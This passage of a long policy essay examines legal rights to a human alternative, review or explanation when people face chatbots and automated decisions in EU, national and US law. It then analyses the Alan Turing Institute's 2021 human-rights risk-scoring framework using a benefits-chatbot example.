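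Estonia's concern about cost is serious here, but a chatbot that answers simple questions could free staff for callers like her. The case for a human alternative also does not depend much on dignity, because her need for income and a fair procedure would justify one even if she found the chatbot polite.

Refusing a care robot has a firmer basis in existing law, because washing or lifting someone against her will interferes with her body. A resident who refuses the robot still needs to be washed, so her refusal means little unless a member of staff can do it. PACE's 2017 proposal fits this situation almost exactly. Requiring humans to do all the washing would go too far, because some residents would rather have the robot. If the home has too few carers, it is hard to say how long a resident may have to wait for one before her choice is no longer free.

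A triage bot in an emergency department asks patients about their symptoms and ranks them by urgency. A man with chest pain who refuses to talk to it should be able to tell a nurse instead, and the hospital should not send him to the back of the queue for asking. But he cannot opt out of the ranking itself, because the hospital has to compare him with everyone else who is waiting. Most of all, he needs a nurse who can notice that he is getting worse and move him up.

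If the bot became clearly more accurate than the nurses, more patients could die if nurses were free to overrule it. Shany's view that consent is not enough for machine-only decisions would then be hard to defend on safety grounds. He could still insist that someone must be answerable for the order in which patients are seen, and a hospital could meet that demand by having a doctor supervise the system without re-ranking every patient.

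Some services would not exist without AI. For example, a small charity might run a free chatbot that gives tenants legal information at any hour in forty languages, but it could never afford enough lawyers to do the same. Tenants can decline to use the chatbot, but a right to a human alternative would force the charity to close the service, and most of the people who lost it would be unable to pay a lawyer. The charity should tell users what the chatbot cannot do and where they might find free human advice, but it should not have to provide that advice itself.

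The same argument is much weaker for a public authority that used to employ people to do the work. A city council that replaces its housing advisers with a chatbot may say a year later that it can only afford to provide the service by machine. But the council still has the same duties, and a tenant facing eviction needs an adviser as much as before.

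## Laws that entitle people to a human being

No treaty or EU law gives the tenant facing eviction a general right to refuse a chatbot. She may have a right to deal with a person for a narrower purpose, because some data-protection, employment, consumer and health laws include such rights. Many of these rights apply only after an automated decision, and few are explicitly based on dignity.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

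The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

The word "solely" excludes many decisions from Article 22. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee genuinely considers the application before rejecting it, the article does not apply. Under EU regulators' guidelines, a token review isn't enough, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had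 reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

The effect on the person also has to be serious. Cancelling a benefit has legal effects, and the GDPR's recitals give two examples of effects that are similarly significant: refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant without human involvement. A film recommendation would not qualify, nor would most conversations with a chatbot, so Article 22 does not help a tenant who simply dislikes talking to Emma.

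An organisation may still leave a significant decision entirely to a machine in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 lets legislators choose the safeguards in the authorising law. As a result, a benefits claimant has a weaker guarantee of human intervention than a bank customer, despite usually having more to lose.

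Article 22 does not mention dignity, a word the GDPR uses only in an article on employment. When the European Commission proposed the rule's predecessor in 1990, it wanted people to take part in decisions that matter to them, and worried about institutions that judged a person only by his "data shadow". This concern is close to the German object formula. The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links Article 22 closely to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". That interpretation is plausible, but a claimant still has to satisfy the article's wording.

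### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score, but it gave only a general description and cited trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), nobody disputed that the credit score was automated or that refusing credit was serious enough, but they disagreed about whether a score could be a "decision" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it could, if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*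 takes this to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the staff nearly always followed the score.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal alone had counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it.

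The court also settled an old argument about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right that people have to exercise. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, had found both readings possible and the consequences far-reaching. If it were only a right, a company could automate any refusal until the person objected. The court chose a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that this prohibition applies without anyone invoking it. A company must therefore have a valid exception before it automates the decision.

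This helps people who never learn that a machine rejected them. But the court did not define "strongly", so a lender may avoid the ruling by giving the score somewhat less weight. Michalsons, a law firm, says that the ruling covers scores used to establish, carry out or end "a contractual relationship", and that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring. A welfare benefit is not a contract, so a claimant would have to persuade a judge that the same reasoning applies to a score that a welfare office follows.

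In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the company that ran the check had used and how, in terms she could understand. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

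### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a statement that a significant decision "may be" based solely on automated processing, but only under the three existing exceptions. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. This data protection proposal, a companion to the Digital Omnibus that delayed parts of the AI Act, is still under negotiation.

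EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, a civil-liberties organisation, also raised concerns about automated welfare decisions under the proposal and mentioned the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. The EU's data-protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition as the CJEU had interpreted it, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

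The change from "right not to be subject" to "may be based only where" would have less practical effect than the change to the contract exception, since both wordings forbid everything outside the exceptions. EU regulators have so far interpreted "necessary" strictly, and expect a company to show that no less intrusive method would work. Under the Commission's version, a bank with plenty of loan officers could let software refuse every application, and would need a person only for the customers who complained.

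Member governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, restored most of the original structure. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's redesign in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that kept the prohibition but accepted, in a recital, the Commission's point about contracts. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, though this would not oblige it to choose a human.

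The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has adopted its own position, which it expects to do in February. The present Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

Other parts of the proposal could also make Article 22 harder to use. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers had used the right to obtain their own data to defend their rights at work. Without that data, a driver may be unable to show that his dismissal was automated.

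The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Council. It replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data, provided the organisation informs people and lets them obtain human intervention afterwards. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This definition is clearer than the EU's, but people have lost the general prohibition on such decisions.

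### A hearing, a review or an explanation

Convention 108, a data protection treaty, dates from 1981, and its members agreed on a modernised version in 2018. Article 9 of that version gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having [their] views taken into consideration". This right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. People may also ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them.

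This is a right to a hearing, and the article does not specify that a human must conduct it. In 2018 it hardly needed to, because only a person could consider an argument. A government might now claim that a language model can too. The treaty's preamble refers to the need to secure human dignity, and its explanatory report requires safeguards so that people are not "treated as mere objects". Of the laws on automated decisions, this one is the most clearly connected to the principle in the Feasibility Study. The modernised version needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was several short in 2025.

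The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is much more specific. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It protects people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, including those who are genuinely self-employed. Suppose a delivery app suspects a courier of fraud:

1. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate his account.
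2. The platform must give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person with whom he can discuss it.
3. If he asks for a review, the platform must send him a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him.

The rights to an explanation and a review also cover decisions that an automated system only supported, so the platform cannot avoid providing either by having an employee approve the result. The rule on closing accounts is a rare case in which EU law reserves a task for humans. The directive's recitals cite the EU Charter's right to working conditions that respect workers' "health, safety and dignity", although most of the relevant provisions are about data and employment.

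Borrowers have gained a similar right through a consumer-protection rule that contains no test of dignity. Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, consumers can demand human intervention if a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing. They can obtain an explanation, put their own case and ask the lender to review its decision. A future applicant in the position of the person who challenged SCHUFA would therefore not need to prove that the bank had followed the score blindly.

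Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a decision but not to a review of it. It covers significant decisions based on the output of AI systems in most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, if the affected person believes that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The recitals name dignity among the rights that a system for deciding on benefits may infringe. But an explanation alone will not change a wrong decision, and people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027 because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

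### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

All of these rights to review assume that the reviewer will notice mistakes. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups by scoring their answers to a questionnaire. The group determined what help a person could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some staff lacked time, and some feared their superiors would object. Nobody knew how many results were wrong, so the figure does not show how many mistakes staff missed.

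An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, avoided that problem by controlling the system's advice. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The applicants were fictional, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work, though they also had nothing to gain from approving unfair advice.

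Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score did not fit. The study recorded real decisions by people who did not know that anyone would later study the fault, though it was not a randomised experiment.

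The contrast suggests that reviewers need their own information, time to consider it and permission to disagree. Someone who sees only the machine's output can do little except approve it. A regulator could ask an organisation how often its reviewers change a decision and how long they spend on each case. However, a high rate of changes could also mean that the model is poor or the reviewers are prejudiced.

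### Reaching a person in customer service

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service is one of the most detailed laws on contact with a human being. It took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies, and companies of any size that provide basic services such as electricity, water, passenger transport, telecommunications and banking.

These companies may not make customers rely exclusively on an answering machine or a similar automated tool. A customer who phones can ask for a person, and the company must deal with 95 per cent of such requests in under three minutes on average. Because this is an average, some customers could wait much longer. The company generally has 15 working days to resolve a complaint. Fines start at €150 and reach €100,000 for more serious violations. For a large bank, the maximum might cost less than hiring enough staff,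 so whether the fines deter violations will depend partly on how often the authorities impose them.

The law implements Article 51 of the Spanish constitution, which requires public authorities to protect consumers. A customer does not have to show that the chatbot humiliated her or give any other reason for wanting a person. The law comes close to creating a right to a human alternative, but only for customers of certain companies and only when they contact customer service.

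EU-wide rules are narrower. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and other intermediaries must give users a way to contact them that does "not solely rely on automated tools". Platforms above a certain size must also have qualified staff supervise their answers to complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts. Since June 2026, a separate directive has let consumers ask for human intervention when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a financial service they are considering buying online. The Commission has considered a more general rule on human contact for its planned Digital Fairness Act.

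A law that California passed in 2025 requires food-delivery apps to connect customers to a person if an automated system cannot resolve their problem. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the same year, would go further by requiring companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a human agent in the United States on request. As its title indicates, the bill is also meant to protect American jobs. Legislators justified the other contact rules mainly as fair treatment of customers and users, and none of those rules requires proof of an affront to dignity.

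### Therapy and refusals of treatment

Illinois has reserved therapy for humans. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

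Clients cannot waive the ban, even if they find a machine easier to talk to. The Act's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems, while respecting individual choice and access to community and faith-based support. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. The Act makes it harder to sell AI as a therapist, but it probably does not cover general chatbots that do not offer therapy, even though many people discuss their depression with them.

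Patients often need a health insurer's approval before treatment, and insurers use software to process the requests. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify treatment on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The software may still approve a request by itself, so patients do not have to wait for a doctor to approve it.

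This division of labour is sensible, but a doctor can sign a refusal without properly considering the case. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help them refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses this weakness more directly. A medical director must individually review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity, and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Like California's law, it protects patients through the rules on insurance and medical practice, and doesn't make dignity the test.

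### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman in Germany loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The office's software compares her application with her employers' records, wrongly calculates that she has not worked long enough, and sends a refusal within seconds, without any official having seen the file.

| Law | What she can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Compliance with the safeguards in the law that authorised the automated decision | The express right to human intervention covers only contracts and consent |
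| GDPR, right of access | Her data and an understandable account of how the office used it | Does not reverse the refusal |
| German social law | Consideration of relevant facts the software missed; a review if she objects | Usually one month to object |
| Modernised Convention 108 | A hearing, and the reasoning behind the result | Needs more ratifications; exception for decisions authorised by law |
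| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, if the system counts as high-risk | Probably unavailable before December 2027 |
| Platform-work directive | Nothing | Covers only decisions by labour platforms |
| Spain's customer-service law | Nothing, even if she lived in Spain | Covers companies, not decisions on public benefits |

German law allows fully automated decisions on social security only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the office must consider relevant facts that its software would not find. If a claimant is refused benefits, her best remedy is also the oldest, which is to object in writing. The office then has to re-examine the refusal. If it refuses again, she can take the case to a social court, which charges claimants no court fees and can order the office to pay. She does not have to prove that a machine made the mistake, though her data will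 help her find it.

Suppose an official signs the refusal but handles two hundred applications a day and almost always accepts the software's result. The office will say that the decision was not solely automated. The applicant can answer that the official's involvement was only symbolic, as the Amsterdam judges found in Uber's case, or that he drew strongly on the software's result, as the bank did with SCHUFA's score. To prove either, she needs to know how long he spent on her file and how often he disagrees with the software, which the office may never have recorded.

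## How the 2021 Turing proposal scores a project

The Alan Turing Institute designed its framework for teams that are still planning a system and can change or drop it. Most laws that entitle people to have a human involved help them only after a machine has dealt with them. The institute submitted *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* to the Council of Europe in September 2021, while CAHAI was still working out what an AI treaty might contain. The framework was meant to give developers a practical way to comply with such a treaty. It runs to more than 300 pages, and the institute asked readers to check the scoring method closely because it was new.

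Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions and helps them apply, and expects it to serve 50,000 people. Under the Turing proposal, the team would go through five stages:

1. **Project summary.** The team describes the chatbot's purpose, data and suppliers, lists the people it could affect, works through the table of rights, and records who is responsible for what.
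2. **Preliminary risk analysis.** The team answers 106 questions. The first 66 look for risk factors, and the other 40 score possible harms.
3. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team decides whom to involve and how, then checks its earlier answers with them.
4. **Impact assessment.** The team and the people affected examine the harms in more detail and plan how to prevent them.
5. **Assurance case.** The team sets out its evidence that it has dealt with the risks.

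The team returns to these stages when the model, the law or the claimants' circumstances change.

In the project summary, the team answers three questions about each principle, including dignity: how is it relevant, how could the system affect the related rights, and what harm could follow if something goes wrong or someone uses the system for another purpose? The last question is useful for the benefits office, which might later be tempted to search the chatbot's conversations for signs of fraud.

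In the third stage, team members compare their own backgrounds with those of the people affected. Engineers who have never claimed benefits might not realise that a claimant could be afraid to contradict the chatbot. The team then chooses how much influence to give outsiders. It can inform them, consult them, work with them as partners or let them make decisions. The preliminary score is mainly meant to help the team decide how much of this work the project needs.

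### Answers that stop a project

The first 66 questions identify moderate, major and prohibitive risk factors. Some are circumstances the team can do little about. The benefits chatbot would have at least two major ones of this kind, because it performs an essential function in a public service and many of its users are vulnerable. These do not stop the project, but the team has to pay particular attention to safety and fairness later.

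A prohibitive risk factor produces the instruction "STOP". The team should not proceed if it answers no, or is unsure, to questions such as these:

- Does the system have a legal basis? (question 3)
- If the system is highly automated and could harm people, can a human control it and intervene? (question 50)
- If the interaction could harm people's dignity or integrity, can they opt out and deal with a human instead? (question 51)
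- If the system interacts directly with people in a way that could cause such harm, will they know beforehand and be able to give informed consent? (question 52)
- If the system profiles people or steers their behaviour, can they find out what data it uses, why, and how it reached its result? (question 59)

The team must also stop if the system is on the EU's list of banned practices, or if the team does not know whether it is (question 7).

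Questions 51 and 52 make the right to refuse and the right to know conditions for going ahead, and both go further than the Feasibility Study. Question 51 requires a human alternative as well as a way to leave the conversation. The guidance for teams that answer "unsure" describes people opting out "if they feel that their dignity risks being violated", so a claimant's own feeling would apparently be enough to justify opting out, a point the Feasibility Study had left open. Question 52 requires consent as well as disclosure. Telling claimants that the chatbot is a machine would not be enough if they had no other way to apply, because they could hardly refuse.

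The institute is more lenient about human review. Question 53 covers, among other things, whether people can demand that a person review a decision. A team with no plans for this has a major risk factor but does not have to stop. Legislators, by contrast, have created many rights to a review and hardly any right to refuse.

Questions 51 and 52 also have a serious weakness, because they apply only if the team decides that the interaction could harm someone's dignity or integrity. A team that considers its chatbot harmless can tick "not applicable" and receive no warning, so the teams that have thought least about dignity are the least likely to get one. A team that does get a warning can still continue with the questionnaire, so the instruction to stop the project works only if the organisation obeys it or a law forces it to.

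### The questions on dignity and life

The remaining 40 questions cover 20 possible harms. For each harm, the team first estimates how likely it is and then how grave it could be. Four of the harms come under dignity:

- confusion or uncertainty about whether one is dealing with a machine (questions 67 and 68);
- humiliation, which includes being made to feel helpless or insignificant and losing a sense of individual identity (69 and 70);
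- instrumentalisation, which means treating someone solely as a replaceable unit, a statistic, a tool for other people's purposes or a thing to manipulate (71 and 72);
- displacement, redundancy or a sense of worthlessness in work, creative life or the community (73 and 74).

The last three are close to Halbertal's categories. The first corresponds to the right to know, but is narrower than the unqualified version in the institute's own table. Here the harm is the confusion itself, so a chatbot that nobody could mistake for a person would cause no harm under question 67, even without a notice.

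The word "solely" makes question 71 more reasonable than the institute's warning, in its primer, against scoring people at all, because a benefits office that scores a claimant but also listens to her is not treating her solely as a statistic.

Question 73 covers only the people the system interacts with, described as "users or decision subjects". Read literally, it excludes the advisers who lose their jobs to the benefits chatbot, although they have the most obvious reason to feel redundant. The impact assessment repeats the question without this restriction.

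Questions 81 and 82 deal with the right to life. A benefits chatbot could contribute to a death, for example by wrongly telling a seriously ill man that he is not entitled to help with heating, or by failing to respond when a claimant writes that she intends to kill herself. But question 81 covers physical, psychological and moral integrity as well as life, and the team can give only one estimate of likelihood. The chatbot is much more likely to upset people than to contribute to a death. The team will exaggerate the risk if it combines the gravity of a death with the likelihood of distress, and will leave out the distress if it considers only deaths. Separate questions about life and integrity would have avoided both errors.

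### The formula and the benefits chatbot

The risk index for each harm is a simple sum:

**risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

| Factor | Lowest score | Second | Third | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1: minor or moderate, with no significant loss of dignity or integrity | 2: serious, with a temporary loss | 3: critical, with a significant and lasting loss | 4: catastrophic, including death and irreversible injury |
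| People affected | 0.5: up to 10,000 | 1: 10,001 to 100,000 | 1.5: 100,001 to 1 million | 2: over 1 million |
| Likelihood | 1: unlikely | 2: possible | 3: likely | 4: very likely |

A total of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The team is supposed to assume the worst case when it scores gravity.

Suppose the office gives its chatbot a human name and a photograph of a smiling adviser. The team thinks this is likely to confuse claimants and that the effect on their dignity would be serious but temporary. It then considers putting a clear notice at the start of each conversation.

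| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Risk index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion, without a notice | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
| Confusion, with a clear notice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Loss of life | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Loss of life, with a fast route to trained staff | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Moderate |

The notice reduces only the likelihood, because it makes confusion rarer but no less serious for anyone still confused. The team should check that the notice works before claiming the lower score, for example by asking claimants after a trial conversation whether they thought they had been talking to a person.

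The risk to life cannot score as low. Even if only a few people use the system and a death is unlikely, the total is 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, which is moderate, so a harm the team grades as catastrophic can never score low. The team can remove the harm from the results by answering "not applicable", but only if the team is certain that the risk does not exist. If the team answers "unsure", the harm gets no score, and the team has to find out more and come back to the question.

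The general advice for a project depends on its highest score. Without the fast route to staff, the benefits chatbot is a high-risk project both before and after the office adds the notice. Averaging the scores would make the risk to life look smaller because the chatbot did well on other rights. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) also proposes a separate index for each right, although it describes a combined index as possible. The disadvantage of using the highest score is that once a project has a high risk to life, treating people with more dignity no longer affects the general advice.

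For high and very high scores, the institute recommends full precautions against every risk and close involvement of the people affected, as partners or decision-makers. With a moderate score, the team may concentrate on particular risks if it has consulted experts and stakeholders. With a low score, the team may also concentrate on particular risks, but it should still ask experts and stakeholders to confirm that the risk is low.

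If a team calls a harm unlikely but it still scores moderate or high, experts and stakeholders should confirm that the harm is unlikely, which is a sensible check on optimism. The team behind the benefits chatbot, for example, would need this confirmation to lower the chatbot's risk-to-life score from 7 to 6.

### Problems with the scores

The risk index depends heavily on the gravity score, which the team chooses. In the institute's sample report, confusion about a machine has a gravity of 3 instead of 2. With that score, the benefits chatbot without a notice would have a risk index of 7 for confusion, the same as for its risk to life. Two careful teams could easily disagree about whether being fooled by a chatbot harms people's dignity temporarily or permanently, and their answers would determine whether they rate the risk of confusion as moderate or high.

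The gravity table puts loss of life at 4 and a lasting loss of dignity at 3, though the proposal states in a footnote that human rights have no fixed order of priority. One could reasonably reply that the table ranks harms instead of rights, and that death is worse than humiliation partly because nobody can undo it. But the ranking still affects the result. If the chatbot is unlikely to cause lasting humiliation, that risk scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while an equally unlikely death scores 6. The proposal labels a 5 "low", which is awkward because the Feasibility Study calls dignity inviolable.

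The awkwardness comes from combining two approaches that Malgieri and Santos (2025) distinguish in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. In a rights-based approach, assessors decide whether someone has respected or violated a right, while in a risk-based approach they estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. The questions that stop a project are rights-based, and the formula is risk-based. Malgieri and Santos think the two approaches can be combined because interference with a right ranges from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and people can measure where a case falls in that range.

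They also complain that many impact assessments use vague or circular terms such as "gravity". The institute's table is partly open to this criticism, since it defines critical harm as the result of "critical prejudices or impairments". The distinction between temporary and lasting harm is more useful, because a team can ask people how long the effects lasted.

The proposal's text and formula are sometimes inconsistent. In the text, a serious harm that is likely to occur, in a system affecting up to 10,000 people, is rated high risk. The formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The intended example may have been a critical harm, which would score 6.5. The printed grid of results also has no column for a minor harm in a system affecting between 10,001 and 100,000 people.

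A third mistake, in the rule for oversight boards, could matter more. The institute recommends a board for some projects that affect more than 100,000 people for at least ten years, if certain harms are at least possible. The rule refers to those harms as questions 64 to 83, which seems to be the numbering of an earlier draft. In the published questionnaire, the questions about the likelihood of each harm run from 67 to 105. A programmer who followed the rule literally would leave out discrimination, privacy and democracy. The institute wanted software to produce the report automatically, so the team using it might never notice the omission.

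A more basic problem is that very different risks can have the same total, so the total alone doesn't show whether a project might kill someone. An app with more than a million users that is very likely to cause a minor irritation scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and so does a possible death caused by the benefits chatbot. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the general point that a likely but mild event may pose a different overall risk from an unlikely but severe one.

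### Can a team add these numbers?

Gravity and likelihood are ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring the distance between them. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner beat another, but not whether by a second or a minute. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that addition and multiplication are therefore undefined for such scales. The numbers are only labels for words such as "catastrophic" and "possible", which cannot be added.

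Ordinal ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper gives the example of two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. The second would probably get a worse rating under an American military standard, because each incident is more serious. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

The institute knew about these objections and cited Krisper's paper. Its main defence of addition is that the categories are approximately logarithmic, so each step multiplies the underlying quantity by roughly the same amount. Analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event (*p*) by the size of its consequences (*c*). On logarithmic scales, adding the scores is equivalent to this multiplication, because log(*p* × *c*) = log *p* + log *c*. Car manufacturers use a safety standard that adds ranks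 on logarithmic scales, although Krisper criticises it for defining some of its categories ambiguously.

Addition also gives more weight to unlikely disasters than multiplication would, which suits the institute's precautionary aim. If the team multiplied gravity by likelihood, an unlikely catastrophe would score 4 × 1 = 4 and a serious, likely harm would score 2 × 3 = 6. When it adds them, both score 5.

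However, the scales are probably not logarithmic. The scale for the number of people comes closest, since its upper limit rises tenfold from one category to the next. The likelihood scale has no percentages, but if "very likely" meant 90 per cent and each step down divided the probability by ten, "likely" would mean 9 per cent. The institute instead defines "likely" to mean that the harm will probably occur.

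The weights also prevent the total from estimating the expected amount of harm, even approximately. Multiplying the number of people affected by ten adds only half a point, while one step in gravity or likelihood adds a full point. The proposal does this deliberately because it treats gravity and likelihood as more important. That is a defensible moral judgement, but it means the total mostly reflects a view of what deserves attention.

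Their other defence is more convincing. The score is provisional and is used to decide how much care and consultation a project needs before people examine the harms properly. It is also cautious, since 32 of the 64 possible combinations come out as high or very high. A wrong score does limited damage if the later stages take place, but a busy team may treat a low score as permission to skip them.

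Krisper would replace risk matrices with real quantities, with ranges to show how uncertain they are. The benefits office could estimate the likelihood of confusion this way by testing the chatbot on a few hundred claimants and counting how many took it for a person. It has no comparable unit for humiliation, and the Turing proposal rejects reducing human-rights risks to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The office could report the measured frequency beside a written description of the harm, without combining the two.

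### Scale, scope and remediability

The impact assessment covers the same 20 harms again, this time with open questions. The team and the people affected discuss how, if at all, the chatbot could humiliate someone and whether it could harm dignity in any other way, instead of estimating how likely humiliation is. Claimants might say that they don't mind the machine's tone but hate having to describe their illness again every time the conversation restarts, a problem that no score would have revealed.

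They then judge how severe each harm would be, using three criteria from the UN Guiding Principles:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is. The team uses the same four descriptions as before, without the numbers, and considers the actual context instead of the worst case. It also asks whether some groups would suffer more than others.
- **Scope** is how widespread the harm is. This includes how many people it affects, what share of a particular group they make up, and how long the effects last.
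- **Remediability** is how far people can be restored to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

The preliminary formula uses the same number of people for every harm, which the impact assessment corrects. Perhaps 50,000 claimants use the chatbot, but only a few hundred are likely to contact it during a mental-health crisis. The number can also be too small. The institute's example is a discriminatory medical model that makes members of a racial group, including people it never assessed, distrust doctors for years.

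Remediability does not appear in the formula at all. The institute offers four levels:

| Remediability | Effect on people | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | They may never overcome the harm | Death, long-term psychological illness |
| Low | They can overcome it with serious difficulty and lasting effects | Lost income, worse health |
| Medium | They can overcome it with some difficulty | Stress, fear, extra costs |
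| High | They can overcome it easily | Irritation, time spent correcting information |

The same mistake can belong at different levels for different people. If the chatbot wrongly delays a payment by a month, a claimant with savings may only be annoyed, while one without savings may lose her home. The team therefore has to ask which groups would find it hardest to recover.

This stage largely leaves out likelihood. The Turing proposal follows UN guidance, which puts the most severe harms first and makes probability at most a secondary consideration, because a low probability can otherwise make a terrible outcome look acceptable. In the preliminary formula, an unlikely death in a system that affects up to 10,000 people scores 5.5, the same as a very likely minor harm, whereas the impact assessment puts the death first.

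Almost any public service could conceivably contribute to someone's death, so a team that applied this rule without considering probability might spend months on a very remote danger while the chatbot humiliated claimants every day. The institute reduces this risk by using likelihood in the preliminary analysis and by requiring the team to address every harm eventually, so severity only determines the order. The institute gives no formula for combining the three criteria. Two teams could reach different conclusions, but each would have to explain its reasons to the people affected, which is harder than defending a number.

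The team and the people affected then write a plan. They should first try to avoid each harm, then reduce it, then restore the people harmed to their earlier position, and only then compensate them. The benefits office could avoid some harm by not letting the chatbot tell anyone they are ineligible. It could reduce the remaining harm by transferring difficult cases to staff, and restore people by paying missed benefits in full. Compensation might cover the interest on money they had to borrow. The plan must also name the people responsible, set aside time and money, and explain how claimants can complain.

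### The assurance case

Engineers in industries such as aviation and energy use assurance cases to show that a system is safe. An assurance case starts with a goal, breaks it into specific claims, and gives evidence for each. The institute wants AI teams to do the same, so that regulators, buyers and the people affected can examine their reasoning.

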